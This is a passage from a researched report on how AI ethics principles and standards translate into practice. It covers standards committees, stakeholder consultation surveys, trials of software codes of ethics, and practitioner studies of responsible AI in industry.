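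The best-documented dispute concerned the meaning of risk. ISO uses the term mainly for risk to the organisation, so a company could weigh harm to job applicants against its own opportunities and profit, whereas the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. According to the same expert, nobody in SC 42 challenged ISO's definition until it came up in JTC 21. US companies had pressed JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited, as its quality management standard. The committee instead agreed to review the text line by line and depart from it where necessary, and the Commission later judged the ISO/IEC standard unsuitable for this purpose. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

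The companies did not get what they wanted in this case, despite their numbers, because the law had set a different aim and the Commission could refuse a standard that did not meet it. Most voluntary AI documents have no such outside reviewer, so who drafts them probably matters more than it does for the European standards that campaigners have studied most closely.

### Six roles around an AI system

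Counting sectors shows how many companies are present, but not whose interests are missing. For that, it is more useful to ask what each person has to do with an AI system. The six roles that Lewis and colleagues proposed could be filled as follows for the hiring software:

| Role | What it covers | Hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Data provider | Supplies the data used to create the system | The contractor that labels old applications, and the people who wrote them |
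| System creator | Designs, develops and trains the system | The software company |
| Operator | Develops and deploys a product or service that uses the system | A recruitment website that builds the ranking into its service |
| User | Uses that product or service | An employer's recruiters |
| Associated stakeholder | Is affected, or considers itself affected, without having any of the other roles | Rejected applicants |
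| Oversight authority | Supervises the others, with their recognition | An equality regulator |

One organisation can have several roles. The software company would also be the operator if it sold the ranking service directly to employers. The phrase "considers itself affected" means that the company cannot end a discussion by declaring that its software does not affect somebody.

Creators and operators are well represented on the standards committees. Large companies that buy AI can also send people, and consumer organisations speak for some individual users. Oversight authorities have a smaller presence. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers in JTC 21 in early 2026, and the Commission has repeatedly urged national authorities to join.

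Associated stakeholders have the weakest position. A rejected applicant is not a customer of the software company and does not work for the employer, so neither the consumer body nor the unions represent applicants as such. ETUC might take up their case, and so might Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, which takes part in JTC 21. People who label data for a contractor outside Europe are in an even weaker position because, although they are part of the supply chain, a European union confederation does not represent them.

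Some affected people are hard even to identify. Lewis and colleagues give the example of the relatives of someone who provides DNA data. The data reveals something about the relatives too, but they have supplied nothing and may never hear of the system.

To include such people, a standard might cover how a creator involves them in designing a system, or how affected people share their own assessments of a product's impact to support a campaign. Lewis and colleagues expected these standards to be harder to write than those between companies, partly because cultures differ in their values and partly because governments had been slow to decide how to regulate AI.

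### Whom developers consult

Most AI guidelines encourage companies to talk to the people their software will affect. Companies can do this without a seat on a standards committee or anyone's permission. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares the intended benefits described in the guidelines with what developers do.

They first read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the EU guidelines, the OECD principles and *Ethically Aligned Design*. They left out guidance from companies, because they wanted to compare the aims of outsiders with commercial practice. The documents gave five main reasons for involving stakeholders:

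- to rebalance the power to make decisions (26 organisations)
- to understand the social setting in which people will use the system (26)
- to anticipate risks better (22)
- to increase public understanding and trust (16)
- to let the public scrutinise and monitor systems (15)

They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Most of the survey questions were about one particular system the respondent had worked on, which made it harder to answer by describing general good intentions.

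The respondents' reasons were mostly commercial. The most common were to understand stakeholders' needs (58%), to understand their concerns (52%), to make the system easier to use (48%) and to fit customers' expectations (41%). Only 14% wanted to increase public trust, and 11% wanted to give agency to the people affected. Those who chose either reason tended to rank it low. Legal requirements motivated 28%, who on average ranked them second in importance.

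The choice of participants followed the same pattern. Typical end users took part in 58% of cases and outside experts in the field in 23%. Affected people who do not use the system took part in only 11%, although 32% of respondents said their system affected such people. The general public took part in 4%, although 28% said their system affected it. At a minimum, then, about six in seven respondents whose system affected the public did not involve it, and about two-thirds of those whose system affected non-users did not involve them.

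Respondents who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group. This result is weaker evidence than the low totals, because 4% of 130 is about five people, and a statistical test could easily miss a real difference with numbers that small.

Specialists in ethics or in users' needs rarely decide whom to involve. Respondents most often said this decision was made by the developers (44%), senior executives (35%) and the legal team (35%). Only 14% named somebody responsible for ethics, and 9% named a user researcher.

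### Why late testing cannot change a system's purpose

Developers consulted outsiders mainly by showing them a prototype (42%) or testing how easily they could use the system (41%). Eight of the ten interviewees said that most outside involvement came late, once there was something to show. None had worked out a system's objective together with its intended users or other affected people, though three had used outside views to check whether the objective was worth pursuing. Nearly all said the objective came from their own management or a customer's.

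For the hiring software, managers might decide in the first month that the product will rank applicants and learn from employers' past hiring decisions. Engineers would then spend half a year collecting data and training the model, while sales staff promise customers a release date. A recruiter would be brought in only after that, to try to find the ten best candidates with a prototype while a researcher notes where the recruiter gets stuck.

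Such a test can lead to clearer labels or a better layout, and might even reveal a dangerous misunderstanding, such as recruiters thinking that a score of 80 means an 80% chance of doing well in the job. But recruiters are asked only to use the ranking, not to judge whether it is sound. A recruiter who doubted that past hiring decisions are a good measure of merit would be asking the company to abandon its data, its model and its promises to customers.

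An applicant consulted in the first month could have pointed out that employers used to reject people with career breaks and that the software would learn to do the same. Changing the plan would have taken little work then. Applicants might also have asked for software that only checks formal qualifications, or for no software at all. IEEE 7000 puts the discussion of values before the system requirements for much the same reason.

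A company can consult stakeholders early and still not act on what they say. Eight interviewees thought stakeholders' views might conflict with their own company's commercial interests, and seven thought they might conflict with the personal beliefs of managers or colleagues. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". The same person had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but management responded only to the possible damage to the company's reputation. These are individual accounts, but they explain why a company might prefer to consult stakeholders late and ask them only narrow questions.

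### How far the survey can be generalised

The respondents are not a representative sample of AI developers. Of the 130, 84% lived in Europe (37% in Britain) and 82% were men. The survey covers little of the practice in the United States or China, where the largest developers are. A quarter had worked on AI for less than a year and another 53% for one to three years, so many may not have been present when their company chose a system's purpose.

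Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They could not select AI practitioners directly, so they filtered for related skills such as coding and asked about AI experience at the start. Some respondents may have exaggerated that experience to qualify for payment. The ten interviewees were respondents who volunteered for further studies.

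The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably biased the results in the opposite direction by attracting people interested in the subject. Practice among other developers may be worse. In an earlier, smaller interview study that Kallina and colleagues cite, participants chosen for their positive attitude likewise knew how public participation should work but rarely saw it at their own companies.

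The figures of 26 of 29 organisations and 11% of respondents should also be compared with care, because an organisation counted if it gave the reason anywhere in its documents, while a respondent had to select it for a particular system. Many of those systems were for internal company use, where sharing power with the public may seem irrelevant. The comparison between affected and involved groups is fairer, because both figures come from the same people describing the same systems.

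Kallina and colleagues propose that the law should require an impact assessment at the start of development, in which a company reports how it and the affected communities agreed on the system's objective. Respondents considered legal requirements important, which suggests that companies would respond to such a law. However, respondents already involved their legal team more often than any other internal group, and a company could easily leave the assessment to its lawyers unless the law also specified which outsiders had to take part and what they could change.

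## Whether principles change decisions, in argument and in experiments

Careful drafting and wide consultation achieve little if reading the finished document doesn't change the decisions of the people who build AI systems. Critics have argued that this is likely, often by comparing AI with medicine. A few researchers have tested it by giving a code of ethics to some software developers but not to others.

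### The comparison with medicine

The principles in most AI guidelines resemble the four that doctors and ethics committees use: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. This resemblance lends the AI principles some credibility. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that they have not earned it, because AI development lacks four things that help medicine's principles work:

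- common aims, and duties to the people served
- a professional history and settled norms
- proven methods for putting principles into practice
- strong legal and professional accountability

Doctors and patients share the aim of making the patient better, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. A hiring software company owes its fiduciary duties to its shareholders. Its customers are employers, and job applicants may want something different from either group. In Mittelstadt's view, this turns ethical decisions into a competition between interests.

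One objection is that hospitals have budgets too, and that private firms develop many drugs. Mittelstadt replies that strict regulation stops medical institutions from sacrificing patients to profit. That is reasonable, but it implies that patients are protected mainly by regulation rather than by shared aims. Law also gives reason to doubt that a profession needs a common aim, because opposing lawyers want opposite results and both must follow enforceable ethical rules.

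Medicine has had a long time to learn from its failures. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, was paternalistic, and later versions gave patients' autonomy more weight. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the US Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines, may never see the people their systems affect, and often work in teams where nobody understands the whole system.

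Computing has some tradition of professional ethics, since the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, adopted a code of ethics in 1972. Mittelstadt considers such codes short, theoretical and lacking in specific norms. Computing could correct that over time, but a more lasting difference from medicine is that AI's principles came before most of the practice they were supposed to guide, while medicine's four principles came after generations of doctors had worked with oaths, codes and cases.

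The argument about methods is that turning "fairness" into a test an engineer can run requires a value judgement at each step, and agreement on the principle does not justify any of those judgements. Everyone at the hiring company might support fairness and still disagree about whether men and women should be shortlisted at equal rates. Doctors seldom reason from high-level principles either, but they can rely on hospital policies and precedents. Mittelstadt found that researchers had tried methods for building values into technology mainly in universities, where people are more receptive to them than in companies.

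This part of the argument is the most dated, because IEEE 7000, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU assessment list all appeared after 2019. But the claim was that AI lacks *proven* methods, and publishing a procedure does not prove that it works. *Codes of ethics for software development*, from bidt, argues that codes cannot settle conflicts between values, and proposes that teams deliberate about ethical questions during development instead. Alpsancar (2023) adds that codes, value-oriented design and audits all depend on continuing reflection, and that working conditions leave very little room for it.

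A negligent doctor can be held accountable through the loss of a licence or a malpractice claim, but someone expelled from the ACM can go on writing software. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, which found that having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour at work unless the organisation built it into its culture and actively enforced it. This is the best evidence in the paper, although organisations that enforce their codes may well differ from others in other ways.

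The law has also changed since 2019. Mittelstadt conceded that if AI ethics led to a unified regulatory framework with clear duties to users and the people whose data a system processes, the principles-based approach "could be deemed successful". The EU AI Act meets this condition only in part, because it imposes binding duties on companies but does not license developers or require them to put applicants' interests first.

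### Whether codes work in medicine

The comparison assumes that medicine's principles improve conduct, but there is little evidence that they do. According to *Codes of ethics for psychiatrists*, studies of whether codes curb misconduct are "conspicuously absent" because it is hard to separate a code's effect from other influences on a decision. The few existing studies have mixed results. In one study of nurses, most participants did not know what their codes contained and saw little practical value in them.

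In a 2017 survey of 500 doctors in Addis Ababa (*Practice of code of ethics and associated factors among medical doctors*), only 30.4% met the researchers' threshold for good practice of their code, and 34% said they always obtained informed consent before providing a service. The results are self-reported and come from one city, so they can't be generalized to the whole profession. They do show that practice can be poor even where there is a code and a long tradition.

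Medicine is therefore too weak a benchmark for the argument, but this does little to strengthen the case for AI principles. If a code has uncertain effects in a licensed profession, there is even less reason to expect much from one that nobody enforces.

Mittelstadt's conclusion is also fairly modest, since principles that cannot *guarantee* ethical AI might still improve some decisions. He accepts that they can focus public debate and raise awareness. His proposals include independent audits, documentation of datasets and models, more attention to the ethics of companies and not just individuals, and licences for developers of high-risk systems such as facial recognition for the police. In *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, Kluge Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022) largely accept the comparison and also want to regulate the profession. They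 point out that as long as anyone may work as a developer, lawmakers have no defined group to which they can apply professional rules.

### Two trials of a code of ethics

An argument by analogy cannot show how large an effect principles have. Experiments can at least put limits on it.

For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. They wrote 11 short dilemmas, drawing on developers' posts in an online forum, recent scandals and an earlier study of business students. The topics included collecting user data, being honest with customers and reporting problems.

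Participants imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers randomly chose 78 to read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. The other 90 read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose between two actions in each dilemma, or answered "unsure".

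The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any dilemma, among either students or professionals. The professionals' answers to six of the dilemmas give an idea of the pattern:

| Dilemma | Chose the first option, with the code | Chose the first option, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility to report | 35 of 49 (71%) | 33 of 56 (59%) |
| Intellectual property | 35 of 49 (71%) | 28 of 56 (50%) |
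| Honesty to a customer | 25 of 49 (51%) | 27 of 56 (48%) |
| Collecting user data | 15 of 49 (31%) | 22 of 56 (39%) |
| Software that evades a test | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |
| Taking work data home | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |

The gap on intellectual property looks large and would have been statistically significant if that had been the only question. But with 11 dilemmas and two sets of participants, at least one such gap is likely to appear by chance, so McNamara and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. The students showed no similar gap, as 13 of 29 chose that option with the code and 16 of 34 chose it without.

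One unplanned comparison did find a difference. The dilemma about evading a test resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an inspection. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal said they would write such software, while some of the other 44 said they would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known cases may influence developers more than a code does. This is plausible, but the study did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and those who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

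In *Codes of ethics in IT*, Kluge Corrêa, Santos and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial with 225 IT students and professionals. The experimental group received a multimedia version of the ACM's 2018 code. Participants responded to ethical dilemmas and assessed their own morals. Again, there was no detectable difference between the groups. Kluge Corrêa and colleagues describe their intervention as passive and recommend testing whether more active exposure to a code works better.

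### What the null results rule out

A trial that finds no effect can easily have missed a small one. Researchers usually calculate the smallest effect that a trial would detect four times out of five. For a dilemma that divides people about evenly, a rough calculation puts this at 27 percentage points for the professionals in the 2018 experiment and 35 points for the students. Correcting for testing 11 dilemmas raises both figures. For the 2025 trial, it is about 19 points on a single question, assuming two groups of equal size.

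On the dilemma about reporting, the professionals' answers are compatible with anything from a 6-point fall to a 31-point rise in the share choosing the first option. Reading a code is therefore unlikely to transform developers' answers, but the two trials could have missed a shift of five points. A trial would need around 1,600 people in each group to detect a shift of that size reliably. Such an effect might still be worthwhile, since a code costs very little to distribute.

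The design of the 2018 experiment may also have hidden an effect. The comparison group had just read that its employer valued strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested whether the code added anything to a general reminder. Some dilemmas also left almost no room for improvement. For example, 32 of the 34 students without the code chose to stay late at the office instead of taking work data home.

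Both trials measured what people said they would do, not what they did at work. This limits how far the results generalise, but it does not obviously favour the code's defenders. Participants answered soon after seeing the code, with no deadline to meet or bonus at stake, which is about as favourable a setting as a code will get. If the code barely affects people's answers there, it probably has even less effect on the decisions of someone who read it years earlier during induction.

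A code could still affect decisions in ways that no trial of individual readers would detect. An employee might cite it when refusing an instruction, or a company might use it to write its training and release procedures. Years of professional education might also influence decisions, even if reading a code once does not.

Some writers have claimed more than the results support. Mittelstadt cites the 2018 experiment as showing that the code has little effect on "day-to-day decision-making", although the researchers did not observe anyone's daily work. Kluge Corrêa and colleagues (2022) cite it among studies supporting the view that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. Failing to find an effect with 168 people is much weaker evidence than showing that there is none.

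### Documentation, reminders and better data

Other researchers have tested ways to help developers while they work. One example is a datasheet, a document that accompanies a dataset and records why it was created, what it contains, how it was collected and what it is suitable for. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed datasheets partly to reduce bias and partly to help people choose suitable data.

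Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested a datasheet in an experiment with 23 people who worked with or were learning machine learning. Each received a sample of face images and a brief from a fictional jewellery chain that wanted to recognise repeat thieves and spot suspicious behaviour. Eleven, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. Boyd deliberately chose images mostly of white people and men. Participants spent about 25 minutes exploring the material and thinking aloud, without being told the study was about ethics.

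Seven of the 11 participants with the datasheet raised an ethical problem unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without it. With such small groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The datasheet also stated that the images came from a mostly white and male source, so some participants only had to notice that statement. Four of the seven raised their first problem while reading the datasheet, and the other three while looking at the brief or the images.

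The recordings are more informative than the totals. One participant read the datasheet in order, joking about not caring about much of it, then reached a question about whether anyone had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it. No one had, and the participant said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". A specific question with an awkward answer seems to have raised a concern that general information had not, which also supports using checklists. But Boyd did not follow anyone through to a finished system, so the study does not show whether noticing a problem changes what people build.

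Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, did examine finished systems. About 400 engineers each built a model to predict people's mathematics scores from the kind of details found in a job application. Most of the engineers were taking a university machine learning course, and the rest were freelancers. The models made predictions for 20,000 people whose true scores the researchers knew, so the researchers could measure the errors directly. In some applications, they also changed the person's gender and nothing else to see whether the prediction changed.

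They assigned the engineers at random to one of four conditions:

- training data with a realistic flaw in how it sampled people, and no help
- the same flawed data, with a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased
- the same flawed data, with the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting the flaw
- data without the flaw

The reminder made the models more accurate, mainly by making their predictions less erratic rather than less biased. The technical paper reduced bias among engineers who understood it. Most engineers did not follow its advice, and their models were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

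Bias came mostly from the data. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder and responding more to the performance incentives, which the researchers also randomized. This experiment is the most realistic of these because the engineers wrote working code for a grade or a fee, though no employer used the models. The hiring company would probably gain more from paying for representative data than from reminding its engineers that fairness matters.

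### Teaching AI ethics through discussion

Longer teaching may succeed where a single reading fails, but *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) notes that most studies of computing ethics courses ask students how interested they are in ethics, and only a few observe them applying what they learned. When surveys compare trained and untrained people, it is hard to tell whether differences come from the training or from the kind of person who takes it. In *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025), people with computing ethics training reported a stronger sense of personal effectiveness, but were not detectably more likely to value marginalised perspectives.

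A trial from November 2026 is stronger on both counts. Qi (2026), in *Information ethics education and artificial intelligence ethical judgment among university students*, randomly assigned 16 classes at three Chinese universities to either a four-week module with weekly 90-minute sessions or their normal coursework. The analysis covered 240 students. The module introduced the principles that recur in AI guidelines and explained why principles alone are not enough, but spent most of its time on group discussion of dilemmas, practice in disclosing AI use, and a debate.

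Students wrote answers to six dilemmas about using generative AI in their studies, such as submitting an essay drafted by a chatbot. Two raters who did not know which students had taken the module scored the answers from 1 to 5. Scores rose 0.35 points more in the module classes than in the other classes, and about 63% of that advantage remained four weeks later. The advantage was about twice the 0.17 points that the trial could reliably detect. Gains were larger among students who used generative AI more often.

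The module clearly changed how students wrote about dilemmas, but some of the gain may reflect learning what the raters wanted, because the scoring criteria came from the same guideline principles that the module taught and students answered the same six dilemmas each time. Students' scores for what they said they would do improved clearly at first, but four weeks later this advantage was less certain than the others. The module students then averaged 3.13, against 3.00 in the other classes, a difference that could easily be chance, although the module students had still improved more since the start.

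Even so, Qi's results contrast with those of the two trials of the ACM code. Qi also relied on written answers to hypothetical cases, so such answers can change when people spend six hours working through the issues. However, the students were learning to use AI responsibly, not to build it, and a software team would have to set aside those six hours in a working month.

### Instructions for coding agents

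Developers now hand much of their programming to AI agents, and some include ethical instructions in the files that guide an agent's behavior. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao (2026) used a language model to classify the contents of 40,079 agent instruction files from 8,893 software projects on GitHub. Statements related to ethics appeared in 39.4% of the files, mostly about accountability, transparency, privacy and reliability. They mainly concerned the software's developers and maintainers, whereas public guidelines are meant to protect users and society.

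Gao did not test whether agents follow the instructions. Testing this would be much easier with agents than with people, because a researcher can give an agent the same task thousands of times, with and without a particular instruction, and examine the code it writes.

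## What practitioners report in surveys and interviews

To learn how managers, deadlines and customers affect decisions at work, researchers have mostly asked the people who build AI systems.

### A review of 161 studies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of "responsible AI", the usual industry name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy and similar principles. The studies date from 2019 to August 2025, and two-thirds appeared in 2023 or later. The review included only studies that involved people who work in industry, which ruled out papers that only proposed a tool.

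Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews (with 27 participants on average), 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people work and asks them about it, and only two ran controlled experiments. The studies are therefore much better evidence of what practitioners report than of what they do.

The participants are mostly Western. Deng and colleagues report in one passage that 130 of the 161 papers include American participants, and in another that about 38% of studies recruited in the United States, figures that are hard to reconcile. Either way, the United States and Britain are the best-covered countries, and only nine papers include anyone from Asia. Most of the studies concern older kinds of AI that sort and predict. Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pace of work may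 create different problems.

Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had previously published studies of the kind they were reviewing. The review counts the growing use of fairness toolkits, including Microsoft's Fairlearn, as progress. These connections are a reason to read its encouraging findings with some care, although the review is not flattering to the industry as a whole.

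### What has improved and what has not

Practitioners have become more aware of AI ethics. Studies published up to 2022 often found developers who had never considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. This is better evidence than most comparisons over time, because the sample did not change.

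The work has also become more professional. In the early studies, it usually depended on individuals who cared about it, and developers sometimes discovered biases "by happenstance". By 2025, Smith and colleagues could interview specialists in AI fairness, many of whom had set up dedicated testing procedures. Companies that employ such specialists are presumably ahead of others, so their practices show what is possible but may not be typical.

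Toolkits and guidelines are now more widely used. Earlier research found that few practitioners used fairness checklists at all, but in 2024 Madaio and colleagues reported that data scientists and product managers were rewriting checklist items to fit their own projects.

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that even people assigned to this work lack the necessary expertise. In 2023, Balayn and colleagues found that many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without knowing which ones suited their system. For the hiring software, one metric might compare the share of all men who reach the shortlist with the share of all women, while another makes the same comparison only among well-qualified men and women. The software could pass one test and fail the other, and a team that doesn't understand the difference may report the better result.

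Practitioners most often complain about a lack of organisational support. Some told Lancaster and colleagues (2024) that deadlines left them time for only superficial bias checks. According to a 2021 study by Crockett and colleagues, small companies face greater difficulty because they are trying to survive and have no dedicated team.

Many tools and guidelines fit particular products badly. For example, fairness toolkits written for systems that classify people are little help to a team whose chatbot gives manipulative replies. Bughin's 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe found that organisations struggled to apply the guidelines of large technology companies, largely because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of development.

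Deng and colleagues report how many papers mention each obstacle, not how many companies face it. A few interviewees can be enough for a paper to count. The totals show that the complaints are widespread and have continued for years, but not whether a typical firm has become better or worse.

### Surveys about firms' own principles

Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, surveyed 99 AI practitioners and legal professionals in 20 countries between September 2021 and April 2022. Of these, 77% said their organisation considers ethical aspects in its AI processes or develops policies for AI projects, 12% said it does not, and 10% were unsure.

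The 77% is hard to interpret because the question combined two different things, so a respondent whose company had published a policy but never used it could truthfully answer yes. The sample is also far from random. Khan and colleagues recruited through industry contacts, law forums and social media, and legal practitioners were the largest occupational group, at 29%.

In the same survey, 81.8% agreed that a lack of ethical knowledge is a challenge for AI ethics, 69.7% said the same about the lack of legal frameworks, and 68.7% about the lack of monitoring bodies. The researchers gave respondents this list of challenges, drawn from an earlier literature review, and people agree with a suggested problem more readily than they think of it themselves. Still, it is striking that so many respondents saw a lack of ethical knowledge when so many reported ethical policies at work. Later surveys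 by Akbar and colleagues (2024) and Bughin (2024) similarly found broad agreement that companies had policies on responsible AI and that these were hard to carry out.

Survey results are less consistent about which principles practitioners value most. Deng and colleagues describe four surveys in which privacy came first. In the survey by Khan and colleagues, transparency came first and privacy third.

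### How a principle gets lost inside a firm

The obstacles are easier to understand in the order a company meets them. The example is again the hiring software company that published a promise to treat every applicant fairly.

The first problem is unclear responsibility. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* describes companies in which responsibility for AI principles is "widely shared but rarely owned". The legal team assumes that the data scientists are checking for bias, while the data scientists assume that the product manager would have asked for a check if one were needed. If the company builds on another firm's model, responsibility is also unclear between the firms. A 2023 study by Cobbe and colleagues, which Deng's team reviewed, called this an "accountability horizon", meaning that each firm in the chain has only a limited view of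 the others' decisions.

When nobody is responsible for carrying out a guideline, nobody chooses a metric for it. *Challenges of Responsible AI in Practice*, a 2025 review by Sadek, Kallina and colleagues, lists the difficulty of measuring success among five reasons why guidelines have so little effect. A company's engineers already have figures for accuracy and speed, so they work to improve those. They have no figure for fairness and therefore nothing to report about it at the weekly meeting.

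Specialists in responsible AI often have to work within a timetable and budget that product teams have set. For example, someone may propose a test for bias only two weeks before a release, when the engineers who could run it are fixing faults that customers have noticed. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025) reports similar accounts of pressure for speed and weak enforcement of ethical standards, though from only nine practitioners.

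Suppose the test goes ahead anyway and finds that the software ranks older applicants lower for no good reason. The person who ran it can write a memo but has no authority to stop the launch. Ali and colleagues found in 2023 that ethics staff in technology companies relied on diplomatic persuasion because they lacked formal power, and took personal risks when they pressed a concern. A few companies have review boards that could intervene, but the boards' authority is often unclear. In this example, the sales director has promised customers a date, so the company releases the software with a note to look into the problem later.

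Removing only one obstacle may therefore achieve little. A person made responsible for a test cannot run it without time, and the result is of little use to someone who cannot delay a release.

### The people who do not volunteer

Most of this evidence comes from people who agreed to talk to a researcher about responsible AI. Such people, whom companies sometimes call "champions", tend to care about the subject, and their colleagues may behave quite differently.

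Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, found that most data scientists at a technology organisation took little notice of its governance team, although the team was committed, wrote clear instructions, trained staff and coached them individually. The researchers discovered this partly by accident while working to improve the organisation's templates, checklists and audits. They observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions over several months in 2023.

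One data scientist filling in a design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team completed its assessment forms after the work was over, to show clients that it had complied. Responsible AI came up once, in passing, in the project meetings that the governance team was invited to. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns with a project, the data scientist immediately said there were none. Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage had taught staff to associate responsible AI with race and gender, and so to see it as irrelevant to a project that involved neither.

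The company had assigned responsibility for its principles, set up procedures and provided training, but the principles still had almost no effect. Interviews with the governance team alone would have suggested a well-run programme, and a count of completed forms would have supported that impression. The researchers studied a single organisation and saw meetings rather than daily programming, but by observing they found a form of decoupling between principles and practice that self-reports could easily have missed.

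Employees who are loyal, or afraid of being identified, may describe their company too favorably, while specialists have an interest in saying that their teams need more staff. Volunteers may also give the wrong idea of which obstacle matters most. Only people who ask for a release to be delayed find out that management will refuse, so interviews with champions may overstate open conflict with management and understate indifference.

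The same problem affects comparisons over time. Once companies had created jobs in responsible AI, researchers could interview the people who held them, and those people would sound more aware than the developers of 2019 even if the average engineer had not changed. Deng and colleagues also report greater awareness outside these roles, but Vaast's study is one of the few that followed the same people over time.

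Nahar and colleagues then tried to engage indifferent practitioners. They built a tool that generates short, unpleasant stories about how a participant's own system might hurt someone. In one story, a program that schedules lift repairs delays maintenance on the accessible lift because few people use it, and a disabled employee is trapped for hours. In a study of 29 practitioners, mostly not champions, those who read such stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary ones, and found about five times as many new categories of harm. The effect is large but was measured in a single session. As Nahar and colleagues acknowledge, lasting changes in attitude take repeated reinforcement, and identifying harms does not necessarily lead to changes in a product.

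### When internal experts carried rules into practice

A small German study had more success with ordinary developers. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, worked inside a startup that makes AI tools for training and supporting industrial workers. The company had about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers was its AI governance officer as well as a researcher, and turned the EU AI Act into work for the developers as follows:

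1. Jarvers extracted 14 requirements from the Act, leaving out those meant mainly for company leaders or outside assessors.
2. The chief technology officer checked that they were relevant to the company's products.
3. In November 2025, eight members of the development team met for a 90-minute workshop. In small groups, they compared the requirements with what they already did and proposed ways to meet them.
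4. The whole team placed the proposals on a chart according to their likely impact and the effort involved.
5. Jarvers and the technology officer made a 12-month plan and entered the tasks in the software the team used for all its other work.

The developers' reactions depended on whom they thought a requirement would help. They liked the Act's rule on keeping logs because they already wanted better records for tracing errors that customers reported, and they installed one system for both purposes. The requirement to tell people that they are dealing with AI took almost no work, since an audit found that the product already did so. But the developers rated the benefit of formal technical documentation, apart from compliance, as "negligible", and rated formal risk management as high effort and low impact. They thought that both mainly served auditors.

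Several things seem to have helped. The managers gave the workshop paid time and attached it to a strategy meeting that was already scheduled. One person had translated the law beforehand, so the developers did not have to. The developers proposed the measures themselves, and the resulting tasks were kept with their other work, not in a separate compliance file. The technology officer's involvement gave the plan some authority. In the organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed, by contrast, the governance team had designed the forms, and staff saw them as extra paperwork.

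This evidence is encouraging but limited. Jarvers designed the workshop, led it and helped to judge the results, and the participants knew that a colleague could identify their survey answers. An outside co-facilitator and an independent second author reduced but did not remove this problem. The study followed the work for only eight weeks, and seven of the eight participants still agreed that governance competes with product improvements for time. The rules also came from a law, not a voluntary guideline, although the company's products were not in the Act's high-risk category and it was largely preparing for duties it might face later.

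Other successful cases also involved outside pressure. Deng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gutierrez Lopez and Halford in which work on explaining AI decisions gained support once it was clear that customers wanted it. Practitioners in many of the reviewed studies also used existing or expected regulation to persuade their managers to pay for such work.

Some teams start with a strong ethical purpose and need less persuading. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking. One team building a tool to screen workers for signs of exploitation considered collecting photographs to tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff supported the idea, but the team left the photographs out because it decided they could put workers in danger.

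Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify three conditions that helped people act on such concerns. The first was spare time and money, which the screening team had because it worked in a research institute. The second was experience in more than one profession or sustained contact with the people affected. The third was a mandate and an organisation that would maintain the work. For example, one interviewee could refuse to share victims' data with the police because protecting victims was the unit's official job. A researcher on a short fellowship wanted to work closely with future users but lacked the resources and connections, and the prototype remained unfinished.

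### The dispute over the "gap"

Many researchers describe this as a gap between principles and practice, in which the principles are sound, or at least usable, but companies fail to carry them out. In *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) gave five explanations for the gap, ranging from a divide between disciplines to an excess of tools, and proposed a broad impact assessment as a remedy. Sadek's team wrote that responsible AI guidelines "currently fail to impact practice". For *Navigating the responsible AI landscape*, Cools interviewed 22 experts at the BBC in 2023 and found a gap on transparency and explainability.

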